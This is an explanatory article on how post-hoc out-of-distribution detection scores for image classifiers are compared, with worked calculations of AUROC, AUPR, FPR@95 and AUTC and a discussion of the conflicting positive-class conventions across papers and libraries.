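# How post-hoc out-of-distribution detection scores are evaluated

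## What is a post-hoc OOD score, and what does a test of one involve?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier has learned. A post-hoc OOD score is a number used for this task, computed from an existing classifier without retraining it. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores, mostly for image classifiers. To compare them, researchers give a classifier some images of the classes it knows and some images of other things, then measure how well each score separates the two groups.

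Out-of-distribution detection is needed because a classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every image, whatever the image shows. A classifier whose classes run from airplane to truck may label a photograph of an apple as a frog, because it has no class for "none of these". Such a classifier relies on what *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as the closed-world assumption, that test data come from the same categories as the training data. When this assumption fails, a diagnostic system may misdiagnose a patient whose disease was missing from its training set, and a driving system may meet a scene in which it should hand control to a human. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) also mentions switching to a conservative fallback policy.

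When a detector flags a familiar image, the classifier abstains and a person has to do work that the classifier could have done correctly. A test therefore has to count these false alarms as well as the unfamiliar images that the detector misses. Familiar images are called in-distribution (ID) and come from the known classes and the same data source as the training set.

### From an image to a decision

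A neural network turns an image into a prediction in stages. Its layers first condense the pixels into a vector of numbers, the penultimate features; a ResNet-18, a common small image network, has 512 of them. The last layer combines these features into one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The probabilities across the known classes add to one, so the classifier has to distribute the full amount among them even when the image is meaningless, and it often assigns nearly all of it to one class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

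The 91% figure can still be useful for comparison if real digits tend to get higher values, though it shouldn't be read as the probability that the noise is a digit. A post-hoc score S(x) only has to rank images x well, with higher values for those more likely to be ID. To turn the ranking into decisions, the user picks a threshold λ, accepts an image if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets λ so that a high share of ID images, typically 95%, pass, which requires no OOD images. A detector is a score applied to one particular classifier, with a threshold when it has to make decisions.

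Post-hoc scores work on an already trained classifier, whereas other methods build detection into the network's training. Post-hoc scores therefore need no further training, and they are easy to compare because they can all be computed from the same network.

### The main families of scores

The simplest scores are computed from the network's outputs. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. The maximum logit is the largest logit, before the softmax is applied. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them similar. Such a classifier may, for example, split its probability among several dog breeds and so give an in-distribution image of a dog a low MSP.

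*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score, log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which sums over all the logits. (The energy itself is the negative of this quantity; flipping the sign makes higher scores indicate ID images.) The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. The MSP therefore depends only on how far the top logit exceeds the others, and adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. In a three-class classifier, logits of 2, 0, 0 and logits of 12, 10, 10 both give an MSP of 0.79, but the energy scores are 2.24 and 12.24. Liu and colleagues found a real example, in which a photograph from a known class and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

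Feature-based scores go one layer back and measure distance from the training data. For the Mahalanobis score, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. The score of an image with features h is

−minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ),

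the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in which a deviation counts for more along directions where the training features vary little. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract from each class distance the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. The resulting relative Mahalanobis distance largely cancels the directions that carry no information about class. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score scales every feature vector to length one and takes the negative distance to the k-th closest training image, with k = 50 in their CIFAR-10 experiments. It needs no Gaussian assumption, and their own statistical test had rejected that assumption for the features of each class.

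Two further methods edit the activations, the numbers passing through the network, and then apply another score. *ReAct* (2021) caps each penultimate-layer feature, for instance at the value that 90% of ID activations stay below, and recomputes the logits. ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large part of an image's activations and lightly adjusts the rest, then usually applies the energy score.

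ViM combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) noticed that some outliers are easy to spot in the features but hard to spot in the logits, and others the reverse. Their method finds the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside the main subspace of the training features, and multiplies its length by a constant to get the logit of an extra, "virtual" class. The constant brings this logit to the scale of the real ones. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the sum of each training image's largest logit divided by the sum of the corresponding lengths for those images. After softmax, a high probability for the virtual class marks the image as OOD.

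### Known classes and unfamiliar images

The tests often use four image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, some of which look very alike. Its 50,000 validation images usually serve as the test set. ImageNet-21K has roughly 21,000 categories, and in this field it mainly supplies outliers. For example, the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes an outlier set of 49,000 images from 980 of those categories.

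Images can be unfamiliar to a classifier in two ways. In a semantic shift, they belong to a class the classifier never learned, such as a picture of an apple given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. A covariate shift changes how images look but not their classes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. The standard test is designed for semantic shift, and researchers disagree about what a detector should do with the blurry dog.

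Images from new classes often differ in low-level statistics too. House-number photographs differ from CIFAR-10 images in both subject and low-level statistics, so a detector that separates them may be responding to either difference. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 better isolates the effect of new classes, because both collections come from the same larger set, Tiny Images, and look much the same.

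### How the baseline paper set the pattern

Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper set the form that experiments in the field usually take. Earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, but Hendrycks and Gimpel took public datasets made for other purposes and used the images as outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

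They posed two problems, predicting whether a classifier will get an image wrong and predicting whether an image comes from a different distribution, and tested the MSP on both. Accuracy would have been misleading, because a detector that always guesses the more common group can score well on it. They therefore used AUROC and AUPR, which cover all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, and AUPR is the area under a precision-recall curve.

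The MSP distinguished outlier images of indoor and outdoor scenes from the SUN dataset with an AUROC of 95% on a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% on a CIFAR-100 classifier, where guessing gives 50%. The CIFAR-10 classifier still gave the scene images an average top probability of 72%, so the MSP ranked images well even though it was a poor measure of confidence. The paper also covered text and speech, with more varied results. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire separated its test data from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed to the similar style of the two sources.

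They asked later researchers to try a variety of tasks and architectures, to report the classifier's accuracy, and to run the MSP on their own classifiers instead of copying the published figures. Comparison with a simple baseline became routine, while image classification became the usual setting. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the practice of using other datasets as outliers and added FPR@95, the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) still follow this pattern in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, reporting that their method's FPR@95 on ImageNet-1K is 6.73% below that of the maximum logit.

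### One test, step by step

In a typical experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 training images and then kept its weights fixed. For the Mahalanobis score, they also computed the class means and the covariance from the training features. The MSP does not need this step.

Next they scored the CIFAR-10 test images. Held-out images matter here because the network has already fitted its training images, which would score as more in-distribution than new pictures of the same classes. They then used the same network to score the test images of SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is a digit, so every SVHN image counts as OOD.

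The test then compares the two lists of scores. The MSP had an AUROC of 89.88%, and the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 67.53% of the house numbers. The plain Mahalanobis score did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 93.92% and 45.49% of the house numbers accepted. Lee and colleagues then added a small perturbation to each input and combined scores from several layers, which raised the AUROC to 99.14%. Both versions are called "Mahalanobis", so the name alone does not identify which one a paper tested.

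Every such figure depends on the classifier, score, ID dataset, OOD dataset and metric. Changing any one of them can change the result greatly, as these comparisons illustrate.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | MSP, CIFAR-10, random uniform noise as OOD | FPR@95 of 23.5% with a DenseNet, 1.6% with a Wide ResNet | Liang and colleagues |
| ID dataset | MSP, DenseNet design, random uniform noise as OOD | FPR@95 of 23.5% after training on CIFAR-10, 88.3% after training on CIFAR-100 | Liang and colleagues |
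| OOD dataset | Mahalanobis, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AUROC of 97.80% on SVHN, 69.56% on Places365 (scenes) | Sun and colleagues |
| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Places365 as OOD | AUROC of 88.64% for MSP, 69.56% for Mahalanobis | Sun and colleagues |
| Metric | MSP and energy, WideResNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN as OOD | MSP leads on AUROC (91.89% to 90.96%), energy on FPR@95 (35.59% to 48.49%) | Liu and colleagues |

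Changing the outlier set can change the ranking of the methods as well as their numbers. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the Mahalanobis score beats the MSP on SVHN, 97.80% to 91.25%, but loses to it by 19 points on Places365.

Averaging over several outlier sets reduces this problem, but the result depends on which sets are included. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found almost no difference between the maximum logit and the MSP on a small CIFAR-10 setup, with average AUROCs of 90.22% and 90.08%. On a classifier trained on Places365, the gap grew to nearly ten points, 85.8% against 76.0%. Much of that gap came from artificial images. Using the maximum logit instead of the MSP raised the AUROC from 72% to 98% on computer-generated blobs, but only from 61% to 64% on photographs of scene types missing from the training set, which is the more relevant comparison for someone worried about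 new kinds of scene.

In Liu and colleagues' results, the metrics disagree on Textures, a collection of surface patterns, as they do on house numbers. The energy score again lets fewer outliers through at the 95% threshold (52.79%, against 59.28% for the MSP) but again has the lower AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). The metrics can disagree even though both use the same two lists of scores, because FPR@95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC depends on the whole ordering.

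## How are AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 calculated?

A reader can calculate AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 by hand for an invented test set of 20 ID images and 5 outliers. As before, higher scores mean "more likely ID".

- ID scores: .99 .98 .97 .96 .95 .94 .93 .92 .91 .90 .88 .86 .84 .82 .80 .75 .70 .60 .50 .30
- OOD scores: .85 .65 .55 .40 .20

The detector does fairly well, but one outlier scores 0.85, higher than eight of the ID images, and one ID image scores only 0.30.

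### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose the detector accepts every image that scores at least 0.50 and flags the rest. If ID is the positive class, each image falls into one of four groups. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines these groups the same way.

| | Accepted as ID | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | 19 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
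| OOD images | 3 false positives (FP) | 2 true negatives (TN) |

The metrics use three ratios of these counts:

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is TP / (TP + FN), here 19/20 or 95%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), here 3/5 or 60%.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), here 19/22 or 86%.

Recall uses only the ID images and the false-positive rate uses only the OOD images, so neither changes if one group grows while its scores keep the same distribution. Precision does change, because its denominator includes images from both groups.

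All three ratios also depend on which class counts as positive. If OOD is the positive class, the same decisions give 2 true positives, 3 false negatives, 1 false positive and 19 true negatives, so the false-positive rate becomes 1/20, or 5%.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

With ID as the positive class, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ID images accepted (vertical axis) against the share of outliers accepted (horizontal axis) at every threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the detector accepts nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up one step for each ID image accepted and right one step for each outlier accepted.

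In the example it climbs to 60% before it moves right at all, because 12 of the 20 ID images score above the highest outlier. It reaches 85% before the second outlier, 90% before the third, 95% before the fourth and 100% before the fifth. Each outlier takes up one-fifth of the width, so the area under the curve is

(0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.86.

The same number comes from comparing every ID image with every outlier. For n ID scores sᵢ and m OOD scores tⱼ,

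AUROC = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > tⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = tⱼ)],

where 1(·) equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The example has 100 pairs. The ID image has the higher score in 12 of the pairs with the top outlier, then in 17, 18, 19 and 20 of the pairs with the others, which makes 86 in all.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of every MSP, for instance, leaves it unchanged. Swapping the positive class and negating the scores also leaves it unchanged because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the probability that S exceeds E equals the probability that −E exceeds −S. They also offer a scale on which an AUROC of 80–90% is "good" and 90–100% is "excellent", but they call it debatable and imprecise.

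### FPR@95 and detection error

FPR@95 is a single point on the ROC curve. To accept 95% of the 20 ID images, the detector has to accept 19, so the threshold is 0.50. Three of the five outliers score at least 0.50, so FPR@95 is 60%. At a given threshold, FPR@95 depends only on how many outliers reach it. If the outlier at 0.85 had scored 0.999, FPR@95 would still be 60%, but the AUROC would drop from 0.86 to 0.74.

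Some papers also report a detection error, which is the average of the share of ID images flagged and the share of outliers accepted. The average gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. Liang and colleagues compute it at the 95% threshold:

½ × 5% + ½ × FPR@95.

In the example this comes to 32.5%. Because the first term is fixed, the number contains nothing that FPR@95 doesn't already contain.

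*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) defines detection error as the lowest average of the two error rates that any threshold can achieve. In the example, the best threshold is 0.70, which flags three of the 20 ID images and accepts one of the five outliers, for an error of 17.5%. The two definitions give very different published figures. For the MSP on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, Liang and colleagues report a detection error of 22.9% and DeVries and Taylor report 12.8%, even though the FPR@95 was slightly worse in DeVries and Taylor's experiment (44.9% against 40.8%).

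### One name for two quantities

FPR@95 has a similar problem, which is more serious because nearly everyone reports this metric. If OOD is the positive class, "95% true-positive rate" means that the detector catches 95% of the outliers, and the false positives are the ID images it flags. In the example, 95% of five outliers is 4.75, so the detector has to catch all five. To do so, it must flag every image scoring 0.85 or lower, including eight of the 20 ID images. FPR@95 is then 40% instead of 60%.

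When ID is the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs. When OOD is the positive class, it is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector misses 5% of outliers. On the ROC curve above, the 60% is read near the top edge, at a height of 95%, and the 40% is read near the left edge, where the detector accepts only 5% of outliers.

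Researchers use both conventions:

| Source | Positive class | What the 95% figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues (the ODIN method) | ID | Outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images |
| *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | ID | The same |
| *Outlier Exposure* | OOD | ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers |
| *OpenOOD v1.5* | OOD | The same, by its stated definition |
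| *No True State-of-the-Art?* | ID | ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers, under the name FNR@95 |

The ID-positive convention is still in use. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines FPR@95 as the share of OOD images accepted as ID. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defines it as the probability that an ID image raises a false alarm. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) measures that same false-alarm rate but counts ID as positive, so a wrongly flagged ID image is a false negative. It therefore calls the metric FNR@95, and notes that the *Outlier Exposure* paper calls it FPR@95.

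Zhang and colleagues justify the OOD-positive convention in *OpenOOD v1.5* partly by citing Hendrycks and Gimpel's original paper, which only partly supports it. In their image experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel call the ID examples positive and the OOD examples negative, then report AUPR once with each class as positive. Their other metric, AUROC, is the same either way, so they never had to decide which class should be positive for FPR@95.

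Software libraries also differ. The metrics code of pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detection methods, labels OOD images 1 and ID images 0, while the evaluation code of another library, detectors, does the reverse. An FPR@95 figure is therefore ambiguous unless its source specifies the positive class, and figures from the two conventions should not appear in the same column of a results table. From here on, FPR@95 again means the share of outliers accepted, unless stated otherwise.

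### Precision, recall and AUPR

The precision-recall curve, whose area is the AUPR, also follows the detector through every threshold, but it plots precision against recall. A common way to compute the area is average precision:

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ,

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall at the k-th threshold, going from the strictest to the loosest. Recall rises only when the detector reaches another positive image. Without ties, average precision is therefore the mean of the precisions at the positive images.

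For AUPR-in, the 20 ID images are the positives, and all images are ranked from highest score to lowest. The first 12 ID images rank above every outlier, so the precision at each is 1. The thirteenth ranks below one outlier, so the precision there is 13/14, and the last ranks below four, so the precision there is 20/24. AUPR-in is the mean of the 20 precisions, about 0.964.

For AUPR-out, the five outliers are the positives and the detector starts from the lowest score. The last two columns of the table show the results when every ID score appears ten times, giving 200 ID images and still five outliers.

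| Score of the outlier reached | Images flagged so far | Precision | Images flagged, ID scores repeated ten times | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.000 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.000 |
| .40 | 3 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 12 | 2/12 = 0.167 |
| .55 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 23 | 3/23 = 0.130 |
| .65 | 7 | 4/7 = 0.571 | 34 | 4/34 = 0.118 |
| .85 | 13 | 5/13 = 0.385 | 85 | 5/85 = 0.059 |
| Mean (AUPR-out) | | 0.645 | | 0.295 |

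The research code in *metric utils* computes AUPR as average precision, whereas detectors joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and takes the area beneath them. In the example, using straight lines would lower the original AUPR-out from 0.645 to 0.606.

Changing the positive class also requires reversing the scores, which Hendrycks and Gimpel do by multiplying them by −1. The detectors code changes the positive label for AUPR-out but passes in the same scores, so it ranks the inputs in the wrong order. With the example's scores, this gives an average precision of 0.14, below the 0.20 that guessing would give. This mistake may explain an AUPR-out that is far too low for the accompanying AUROC.

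### Why AUPR depends on the class mix

Repeating the ID scores did not change how well the detector separates the two groups. The AUROC is still 0.86 because the pair counts and their total are all ten times larger. FPR@95 is still 60%, and its OOD-positive counterpart is still 40%. But AUPR-out falls by more than half, and AUPR-in rises from 0.964 to 0.996.

The reason is visible in the formula for precision. Let π be the share of positives in the test, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Then

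precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The ROC curve plots R against F, and neither depends on π. In both versions of the test, the detector has to flag 40% of the ID images to catch all five outliers. This produces eight false alarms in the first version and 80 in the second.

A guessing detector has a precision of about π at every recall, so its AUPR is about π too. AUPR-out fell from 0.645 in the original test to 0.295 in the enlarged one, but it rose from about 3 times the guessing value (0.20) to about 12 times (0.024). Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the guessing value next to each AUPR to allow this comparison. In their results, the MSP had an AUROC of 95% both for separating CIFAR-10 images from scene photographs and for separating news stories on the 40 subjects a classifier was trained on from stories on 12 others. AUPR-out was 97% for the images, where guessing would have given 67%, and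 60% for the news stories, where guessing would have given 7.2%.

DeVries and Taylor provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the ID images, the classifier design and the score the same. They tested the MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 ID images against single outlier sets of roughly 10,000 images and against five such sets pooled. Pooling reduced the share of ID images in the test from about half to about a sixth, which lowered AUPR-in. It was between 88.9% and 93.4% on the three single sets in their main results, and 73.3% on the pool. AUPR-out rose to 98.1%. The AUROC on the pool was 92.9%, within the range for the single sets (91.0% to 93.7%).

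When outliers are rare, precision can drop drastically. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* test has 655 outliers and 48,365 ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best FPR@95 of 64.4% on it for a conventionally supervised classifier with a post-hoc score. At that threshold the detector flags about 233 outliers and roughly 2,418 ID images, so about one flag in eleven is correct. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the same two error rates would make almost nine flags in ten correct.

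### Does AUPR suit imbalanced data better?

This sensitivity to the class mix is the usual argument for AUPR. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported it alongside AUROC because they considered AUROC less than ideal when one class is much more common than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make the same argument about bioinformatics, where negatives often far outnumber positives. They found that ROC plots can mislead because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of negatives that the classifier gets right. Even at 95% specificity, false positives can far outnumber true positives if negatives are common enough. *Precrec*, a paper on software for drawing both kinds of curve, repeats the warning and gives the search for microRNA genes as an example of heavily imbalanced data.

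In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the widespread claim that AUPR is generally the better metric for comparing models on class-imbalanced data. They argue that it can do harm, because it can unduly favour improvements in subpopulations where positives are more common. For instance, if a disease is more common among one hospital's patients, AUPR may favour a model that improves predictions for those patients over one that improves predictions for everyone else.

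The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about how people read a plot and the other is about how to choose between models. An operator can learn from precision what fraction of flags will be correct, which the ROC curve doesn't show. But the area under the precision-recall curve is an average over thresholds, and it weights mistakes unevenly. In the original example, suppose an improved detector swaps the scores of the outlier at 0.40 and the ID image at 0.30, so that the outlier now scores lower. This puts one more pair in the right order and raises AUROC by 0.01. Swapping the outlier at 0.85 with the ID image at 0.84 raises AUROC by the same amount. AUPR-out, however, rises by 0.067 after the first swap and by 0.006 after the second. That weighting makes sense for someone who will inspect only the few most suspicious images, but class imbalance alone doesn't justify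 it.

In OOD tests, the class mix usually depends on the sizes of the datasets used rather than the rate of outliers in some application. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich partly addressed this by using one outlier for every five ID images in all their experiments. This makes their AUPR values comparable across outlier sets, but a user who expects one outlier in a thousand still can't read the detector's future precision from them. The formula above, with the user's own π, is more useful for that than any published AUPR.

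### When the metrics disagree

AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 can rank two detectors in opposite orders only if their ROC curves cross. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, the detector with the higher curve has a lower false-positive rate at every recall and, by the precision formula, higher precision too.

We can compare the detector from the worked example, A, with another detector, B, on the same 25 images. B separates three of the outliers perfectly, scoring them below every ID image, but it scores the other two far too high. Only eight ID images score above the highest-scoring outlier, and only 12 score above the second highest.

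| Share of outliers accepted | ID images that A can accept | ID images that B can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 20% | 85% | 60% |
| 40% | 90% | 100% |
| 60% | 95% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

A's curve is higher on the left and B's is higher from 40% onwards. The metrics weight these regions differently, so they don't all rank A and B the same way.

| Metric | A | B | Better detector |
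|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.80 | A |
| AUPR-in | 0.964 | 0.939 | A |
| AUPR-out | 0.645 | 0.725 | B |
| FPR@95, ID positive | 60% | 40% | B |
| FPR@95, OOD positive | 40% | 60% | A |

AUROC averages over the whole width of the ROC plot, and A's lead on the left outweighs B's on the right. AUPR-out depends most on the lowest-scoring images, which B gets entirely right. The last two rows show that, because of the confusion over the positive class, two papers could test A and B on the same images, both report "FPR@95", and rank them in opposite orders.

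Published results show the same kinds of disagreement. Liang and colleagues' ODIN modifies the MSP by dividing the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly perturbing the image. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, it cut FPR@95 from 45.6% to 25.5% and raised AUROC from 91.0% to 92.1%, but AUPR-in fell slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. A difference that small might be chance, but DeVries and Taylor found the same pattern with their own networks and the pooled outliers. ODIN was better on FPR@95 (25.0% against 36.1%) and AUROC (93.4% against 92.9%) but worse on AUPR-in (71.6% against 73.3%). AUPR-in is most sensitive to outliers at the top of the ranking, so ODIN probably separated outliers better in general but gave a few of them some of the highest scores.

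AUPR-out can also rank methods differently from AUROC and FPR@95, so the choice of which metric to report can determine which method looks better. In *Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks and colleagues compared the MSP with DeVries and Taylor's own method, which trains an extra output of the network to estimate its confidence. For CIFAR-10, this output did better than the MSP on AUROC (86.9% against 84.4%) and on OOD-positive FPR@95 (38.7% against 49.3%, where lower is better), but worse on AUPR with OOD as the positive class (48.6% against 51.9%).

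Which outliers are harder to detect can also depend on the metric. Liang and colleagues tested the MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Gaussian noise was easier to detect than shrunken Tiny ImageNet images by AUROC (84.3% against 72.2%) but much harder by FPR@95, with the detector accepting 99.2% of the noise images and 79.2% of the Tiny ImageNet ones. Random guessing would accept only 95%. Both noise figures make sense if the network gives nearly all noise images about the same score, with 84% of the ID images scoring above that level and 16% below it. The AUROC is then 84%, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the ID images is below the noise scores, so the detector accepts practically all of the noise.

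## What can these metrics hide?

AUROC and FPR@95 can hide how narrowly a detector separates ID images from outliers. Suppose one detector scores every ID image at 0.9 and every outlier at 0.1, while another scores them at 0.51 and 0.49. Both have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero, because both score every ID image above every outlier. But a user has to set the threshold before seeing the outliers. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 works for the first detector, while for the second, a threshold of 0.48 accepts every outlier and one of 0.52 flags every ID image.

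In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) use nine invented detectors to argue that a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one threshold separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. It doesn't measure how wide the range of good thresholds is, or whether a threshold that works for one kind of outlier works for another.

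### One threshold for every outlier

Benchmarks usually evaluate each dataset pairing separately, and some metrics fit the threshold to the outliers in that pairing. DeVries and Taylor's detection error uses the best threshold for each outlier set, and FPR@95 with OOD as the positive class uses the threshold that catches 95% of each set. A deployed detector can't do this, because it would have to know where an outlier came from to choose the right threshold. FPR@95 with ID as the positive class avoids the problem because it uses the same threshold for every outlier set.

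Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN on a DenseNet with SNGP as detectors for CIFAR-10, using two common thresholds. SNGP isn't a post-hoc score, because it is a network trained specially to give better uncertainty estimates. The first threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. They chose the second using CIFAR-100 as a validation set, so that the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged equalled the share of CIFAR-100 images missed.

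| Outliers | Detector | AUROC | Missed, threshold from CIFAR-10 | Missed, threshold from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | ODIN | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| TinyImageNet | SNGP | 97.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SVHN | ODIN | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SVHN | SNGP | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

At the threshold from CIFAR-10, ODIN misses 4.3% of TinyImageNet but 50.9% of the house numbers in SVHN. A threshold fitted to SVHN would make the result look far better, with 18.5% of the house numbers missed and 18.5% of CIFAR-10 flagged. The CIFAR-100 threshold comes close to that result without using any house numbers, but it flags 19.6% of CIFAR-10 images, about four times as many as the CIFAR-10 threshold does. A user might accept the extra false alarms to catch more house numbers, but they would help very little with TinyImageNet, because ODIN was already catching nearly all of those images.

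Computing AUROC on the pooled outlier sets wouldn't reveal differences in their miss rates at a common threshold. AUROC is the fraction of inlier-outlier pairs that the score orders correctly, so the pooled value is the average of the separate values, weighted by the number of outliers in each set. Revealing the differences requires reporting each set's miss rate at that threshold.

### The area under the threshold curve

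To measure separation directly, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. At each threshold λ, let A(λ) be the share of ID images flagged and B(λ) the share of outliers accepted. Then

AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ [A(λ) + B(λ)] dλ.

Lower is better. The value is 0 if every ID image scores 1 and every outlier scores 0, and 0.5 if the two groups have identical scores.

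Half the sum in the brackets is the detection error at λ, so AUTC is the detection error averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The integral also has a simple solution. The area under A is one minus the mean ID score, and the area under B is the mean outlier score, which gives

AUTC = ½ (1 − mean ID score + mean outlier score).

AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between two means. In the previous section's invented test of 20 ID images and five outliers, the means are 0.825 and 0.53, and AUTC is 0.353.

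The mean scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images can be far apart even when many individual scores overlap. On TinyImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%) because its mean scores are 0.47 apart and ODIN's are 0.33 apart. Choosing a detector by AUTC would therefore favor SNGP, although it misses more than three times as many TinyImageNet images as ODIN at the threshold set from CIFAR-10 and has a lower AUROC.

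AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled. Squaring every score in the invented test preserves their order, and moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 keeps every decision the same, but AUTC improves from 0.353 to 0.309. A more extreme rescaling could stretch the gap between 0.65 and 0.70 to fill almost the whole scale. Nearly all thresholds would then fall where this detector makes the fewest errors, and AUTC would approach 0.175, which is DeVries and Taylor's detection error for the same test, even though the detector would be no better than before.

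This is a particular problem for post-hoc scores because some, such as energy scores and Mahalanobis distances, don't lie between 0 and 1. Evaluators have to choose how to convert them, and the choice affects the result. If the lowest and highest scores in the test define the scale, one image with an extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow range.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to rescaling, weights both kinds of error equally, and rewards extreme scores even where a user would prefer the score to match the probability of being OOD. They leave open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection. For each detector in their experiment, moving the common threshold had the largest effect on the outlier set with the worst AUTC, but that set also had the worst AUROC. The case for reporting errors at one common threshold is much stronger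 than the case for AUTC, and they recommend reporting these errors alongside any summary metric.

### How many flags are right?

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how common outliers are in use. If a detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 80% of OOD inputs, a smaller share of its flags will be correct when outliers are rarer.

| | 1% of inputs are OOD | 50% of inputs are OOD |
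|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs flagged | 80 of 100 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| ID inputs flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 94% |
| Share of accepted inputs that are OOD | 0.2% | 17% |

When outliers are common, the flags are reliable, but about one accepted input in six is an outlier.

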